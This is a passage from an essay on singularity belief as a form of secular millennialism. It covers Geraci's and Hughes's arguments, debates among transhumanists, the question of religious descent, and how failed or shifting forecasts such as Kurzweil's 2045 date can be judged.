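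Geraci also tried to measure how far these ideas had spread. In a survey he advertised on robots.net and elsewhere, 30 percent of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one of the books, but the respondents were self-selected and may not have believed what they read. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci they had never discussed the claims. When the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity in 2008, most of its contributors were sceptical. This evidence shows that the ideas were well known, but not that they guided much research.

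### Who would be saved

In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes (2012), who has directed the World Transhumanist Association, calls the people who organise their hopes around the singularity a "millennialist spinoff sect" of transhumanism. He reports that most of them expected the singularity by 2050, but only a minority of transhumanists did.

Hughes thinks most of this group expect to be among the lucky few who merge with superintelligence. He calls this a "Left Behind" expectation, after the American novels about people who miss the Rapture. His clearest example is Moravec's warning that more advanced beings might consume "humans who dally too long on slow Earth", which makes salvation depend on adopting early.

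Other believers reject the comparison. Hughes quotes a Wikipedia list of differences, probably written by one of them, which says that the singularity has natural causes, depends on what people do, has an uncertain outcome, gives insiders no privileges and involves no revenge on unbelievers. The last point is true of almost all believers' accounts. Even Moravec's laggards die because they are slow, not because they doubted. Whether the other points hold depends on the believer. Kurzweil leaves little room for human choice about whether the singularity happens, and Moravec's future plainly favours insiders. Natural causes don't distinguish belief in the singularity from the beliefs of UFO movements.

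The question of who benefits has also led to political criticism. Geraci and Robinson report that Syed Mustafa Ali faulted Geraci's work for ignoring the history of race and colonialism. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, 2024) argues that singularitarianism, transhumanism and five related movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, and that the promise of utopia now helps AI companies avoid accountability for the harm they do. Hughes disputes the inheritance, replying that almost all transhumanists insist on reproductive freedom, and that they trace their ideas to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who rejected the authoritarianism of eugenics. Both accounts can be partly true, because people can reject a movement's methods and keep some of its goals.

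In *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker (2025) makes a related criticism of technology billionaires, whose promised futures offer transcendence and are also good for business. Grba (2025) thinks that speculation about superintelligence and the singularity drives practices in the AI industry. Money is often a simpler explanation for such promises than theology, because a chief executive who needs investors has a reason to announce a singularity with or without the influence of Christianity.

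### Warnings from inside

The Extropians and their friends made the same accusation years before most of these critics did. In September 2001, Ingdahl asked on their list whether the idea of a singularity was "the last grasp" of Christian eschatology. He suspected that some transhumanists had found unlimited development too great a leap, and so "had to invent an end time" after which discussion was pointless. He feared that they would end up like medieval philosophers counting angels on the head of a needle, except that they would be counting "Jupiter brains" (computers the size of planets).

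In his reply, Sandberg rejected Ingdahl's history but shared the worry. He said he often complained that people discussing the singularity sounded like theologians "or worse, millennialist believers". He compared the idea to flypaper because people wasted their energy on the far future instead of working out how to get there.

In 1998 he had applied this criticism mainly to the Transcension, which he considered the most overwhelming meaning of the word and therefore the most dangerous. The claim that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards ends the discussion just as "It is the Will of God" does. It also makes many people feel helpless, because they come to see the event as destiny. The inflection-point definition doesn't carry this risk, since people can always ask how fast progress is and what limits it.

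Max More worried that believers might become passive. In More and Kurzweil, he said that the singularity was likely to attract people who wanted salvation, especially if they thought it would come on a certain date through the work of others. He called them "Passive Singularitarians". He already knew a "distressing number" of people who hoped to live for centuries but apparently did not exercise or eat healthily, because they expected medicine to cure ageing in time. He liked Vinge but thought Vinge's phrase about throwing away all the previous rules came close to encouraging belief in a "Future Rapture".

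Vinge admitted to a bias. He suspected that his interest in the subject came from a hope that reason and machines would satisfy "some kind of inner needs". He saw the same danger in a 1998 essay by Yudkowsky, who argued that the singularity was both good and practically inevitable. Vinge felt strongly drawn to the argument, so he distrusted his reaction. He observed that many of the most successful ideologies combine these two claims, whether or not they are true, but added that sometimes they are.

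David Brin provided an example of what Vinge meant. In the same discussion, he described a long tradition of enthusiasts who had expected technology to transform human life, including those who promised that nuclear power would be too cheap to meter. He then wrote that he too believed a singularity was very likely, because "The alternative is simply too awful to accept." He feared that weapons of mass destruction would spread faster than wisdom. This fear is a good reason to want a singularity, but it doesn't make one more likely. Teilhard made the same mistake when he was confident that humanity would not die out early.

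### Does resemblance show descent?

Geraci argues that belief in transcendent machines and uploading results from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic traditions, rather than merely resembling them. In *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, Ben Jones (2022) explains why claims of this kind need more evidence than a resemblance. A wet driveway doesn't prove that it rained, because a sprinkler might have been on. Similarly, a writer who describes catastrophe may have been influenced by Revelation, but may instead have read a history of war.

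Jones would limit the study of secular apocalyptic thought to writers who explicitly mention religious apocalyptic ideas and find them appealing. Teilhard and Tipler easily meet this condition. Kurzweil partly meets it, since he has written of the need for a new religion, but he also put a joke picture of himself as a street prophet in one of his books. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't meet it, because it is only about machines designing machines. The condition excludes people who absorbed religious ideas without noticing, but it keeps scholars from interpreting too many ideas as apocalyptic.

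Geraci's best evidence that Western hopes for AI descend from Christianity is a comparison with Japan, where, he argues, Shinto and Buddhism allow machines to be sacred without promising escape from the body. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced their first industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori said that robots have the Buddha-nature. This contrast would be harder to explain if Christianity had not influenced Western hopes for AI, but Japan and the West differ in many ways besides religion. The hope for a perfect society of very long-lived people is also not only Jewish or Christian. Hughes describes a Buddhist text in which a coming Buddha establishes a kingdom without war or want, where people live for 80,000 years.

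Some scholars trace far more than the singularity to religion. Geraci cites David Noble, who found that Christians often developed technology in expectation of the millennium or to regain the perfection of Adam. The philosopher Karl Löwith, whom Jones discusses, thought that the whole modern idea of progress came from Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of history. If Löwith was right, the FAQ's definition has religious roots, because it starts from the claim that progress has been speeding up throughout history. Vaccination campaigns and five-year plans would also have these roots. We can't use them to judge which forecasts to believe, because so many successful and unsuccessful projects share them.

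Hans Blumenberg, a critic of Löwith, distinguished eschatology, in which an event breaks into history from outside, from the idea of progress, which extends something already present into the future. Kurzweil's smooth curve fits the idea of progress. An overnight transformation feels more like eschatology, although a machine people built would still come from inside history.

The political theorist Judith Shklar argued that communism should not be called millennialist, because communists never promised eternal salvation. Her objection supports Geraci's argument, since Moravec and Kurzweil do promise something close to it.

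Even a proven religious origin would not make a theory false. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began as a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers later found support for it in radiation left over from the hot early universe.

### Kurzweil's inversion

Kurzweil answered More's warning about the Rapture by suggesting that the human desire for salvation might exist "precisely to anticipate the Singularity", in which case religions had hijacked the singularity rather than the reverse. Like More, he disliked passive believers, because technology could still go badly wrong.

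His suggestion lacks a mechanism, because evolution can favour a desire that helped people's ancestors, but not one that will become useful only thousands of years later. A simpler explanation is that people have always known they will die and have rarely wanted to. Some responded with religion and others with medicine. People also told stories about flying long before anyone built an aeroplane, but those stories were neither predictions of the aeroplane nor evidence that it could not fly.

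Some religious people welcome the resemblance. In *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008), the Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon translated Hughes's advice to futurists into Mormon terms. He wrote that prophecies of disaster can be warnings we should act on, and that people are called to help bring about the millennium themselves.

The Catholic Church opposes such projects. Its Catechism rejects attempts to achieve within history a hope that can be fulfilled only beyond it, and condemns "secular messianism" in particular. In January 2025 the Vatican's note on artificial intelligence, *Antiqua et Nova*, warned against looking to AI for the meaning that people should seek in God, and said it is idolatry to put a human artefact in God's place. These objections are about what people should worship and hope for, so they would still apply if superintelligence arrived when predicted.

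### When the comparison counts against a forecast

In *Engineering Prophecies* (2018), Geraci used the religious parallel as evidence that the forecasts were wrong. He argued that no apocalyptic vision has ever come true, so there is no reason to believe the latest. A common rule of thumb estimates the chance of success by dividing the number of past successes plus one by the number of attempts plus two. After 100 failed prophecies, this gives the next one a 1 in 102 chance of coming true.

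The record is much better if we count predictions that a machine will surpass people at a particular task. Past prophecies failed because visions and calculations from scripture had no connection with future events, so it matters most whether a forecaster's method has one. Geraci granted that technical progress is measurable, which he thought more promising than a dream, but he also wrote that Moravec's future looked little closer than it had in the 1980s. That judgement now looks wrong about machine intelligence but still holds for uploading, which nobody has achieved.

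The comparison is more useful for judging how much weight to give to other people's belief. Suppose you think a forecast has a 10 percent chance of being right. You then learn that many clever engineers believe it, and you think they are nine times as likely to do so if it is right as if it is wrong. Your estimate should rise to 50 percent. If you then discover that they would have believed it whether or not it was right, because it would mean they won't die, your estimate should return to 10 percent. It should not fall to zero, because a comforting belief can still be true.

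Predicted dates that keep moving are a stronger warning. The scholar Jacqueline Stone uses the term "managed millennialism" for belief in a salvation that will come soon enough to make effort worthwhile, but not so soon that it disrupts daily life. Finney's remark that the singularity always stayed 20 to 30 years in the future fits this description well. The effect can be measured by dividing the change in the predicted date by the number of years that have passed. The singularity Finney describes scores 1, because its predicted date moves back a year for every year that passes. A forecast that scores near 1 for decades gives no information about when the event will happen.

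Kurzweil scores 0, since he has kept to 2045. This makes his forecast testable, but a date that never moves can also be a sign that the forecaster is ignoring new evidence. Between 2005 and 2023, the computing power a dollar buys fell about twentyfold behind his 2001 formula. At the actual pace, it would take almost six more years to reach the level the formula gave for 2023. Better software may have made up for the shortfall, or he may have allowed a margin for error, but if neither is true, he should have changed his date.

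Believers can also save a failed prophecy by changing its meaning. According to *Millenarism*, when the promised day passes, some movements break up, while others postpone salvation or reinterpret it as something spiritual. A few decide that it has already happened. Members of the Oneida community, a nineteenth-century American commune, believed that they were already living in the millennium. Altman's 2025 claim that humanity was past the event horizon and Hassabis's use of "singularity" for the present era have the same form. Both men could point to real advances in AI, whereas the members of Oneida had no visible kingdom of God as evidence. But if "singularity" applies equally to the present and to a transformed future, it can no longer be wrong to call either one the singularity.

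A good forecast can be proved wrong before its date arrives. Von Foerster's doomsday equation sounds as apocalyptic as Revelation, but by the 1980s people could see from population growth that it had failed, about forty years before the date it predicted. Kurzweil's forecast of human-level machines by 2029 can be checked in a similar way, unlike his claim that the universe will eventually wake up.

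Uploading combines both kinds of claim. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot asked in the title of a 2012 essay, *Software Immortals*, whether it was a matter of science or faith. Engineers could test whether a copied mind has your memories and behaves as you do. But anyone hoping for immortality cares most about whether they would survive, and interviewing the copy could not settle that, because it would insist that it was you either way.

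*New Religious Movements* describes "avertive apocalypticism", in which a prophet announces a disaster that the faithful can prevent. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, followers of Elizabeth Clare Prophet recited decrees to stop a nuclear war. No war came, which they could take as proof that the decrees had worked. Warnings about AI can have the same structure, because if developers add safeguards and no catastrophe follows, either the safeguards worked or there was never any danger. Flood warnings also have this structure, but engineers can check whether a levee holds back water. AI developers can similarly test the same model with and without a safeguard, but only for dangers they can reproduce safely.
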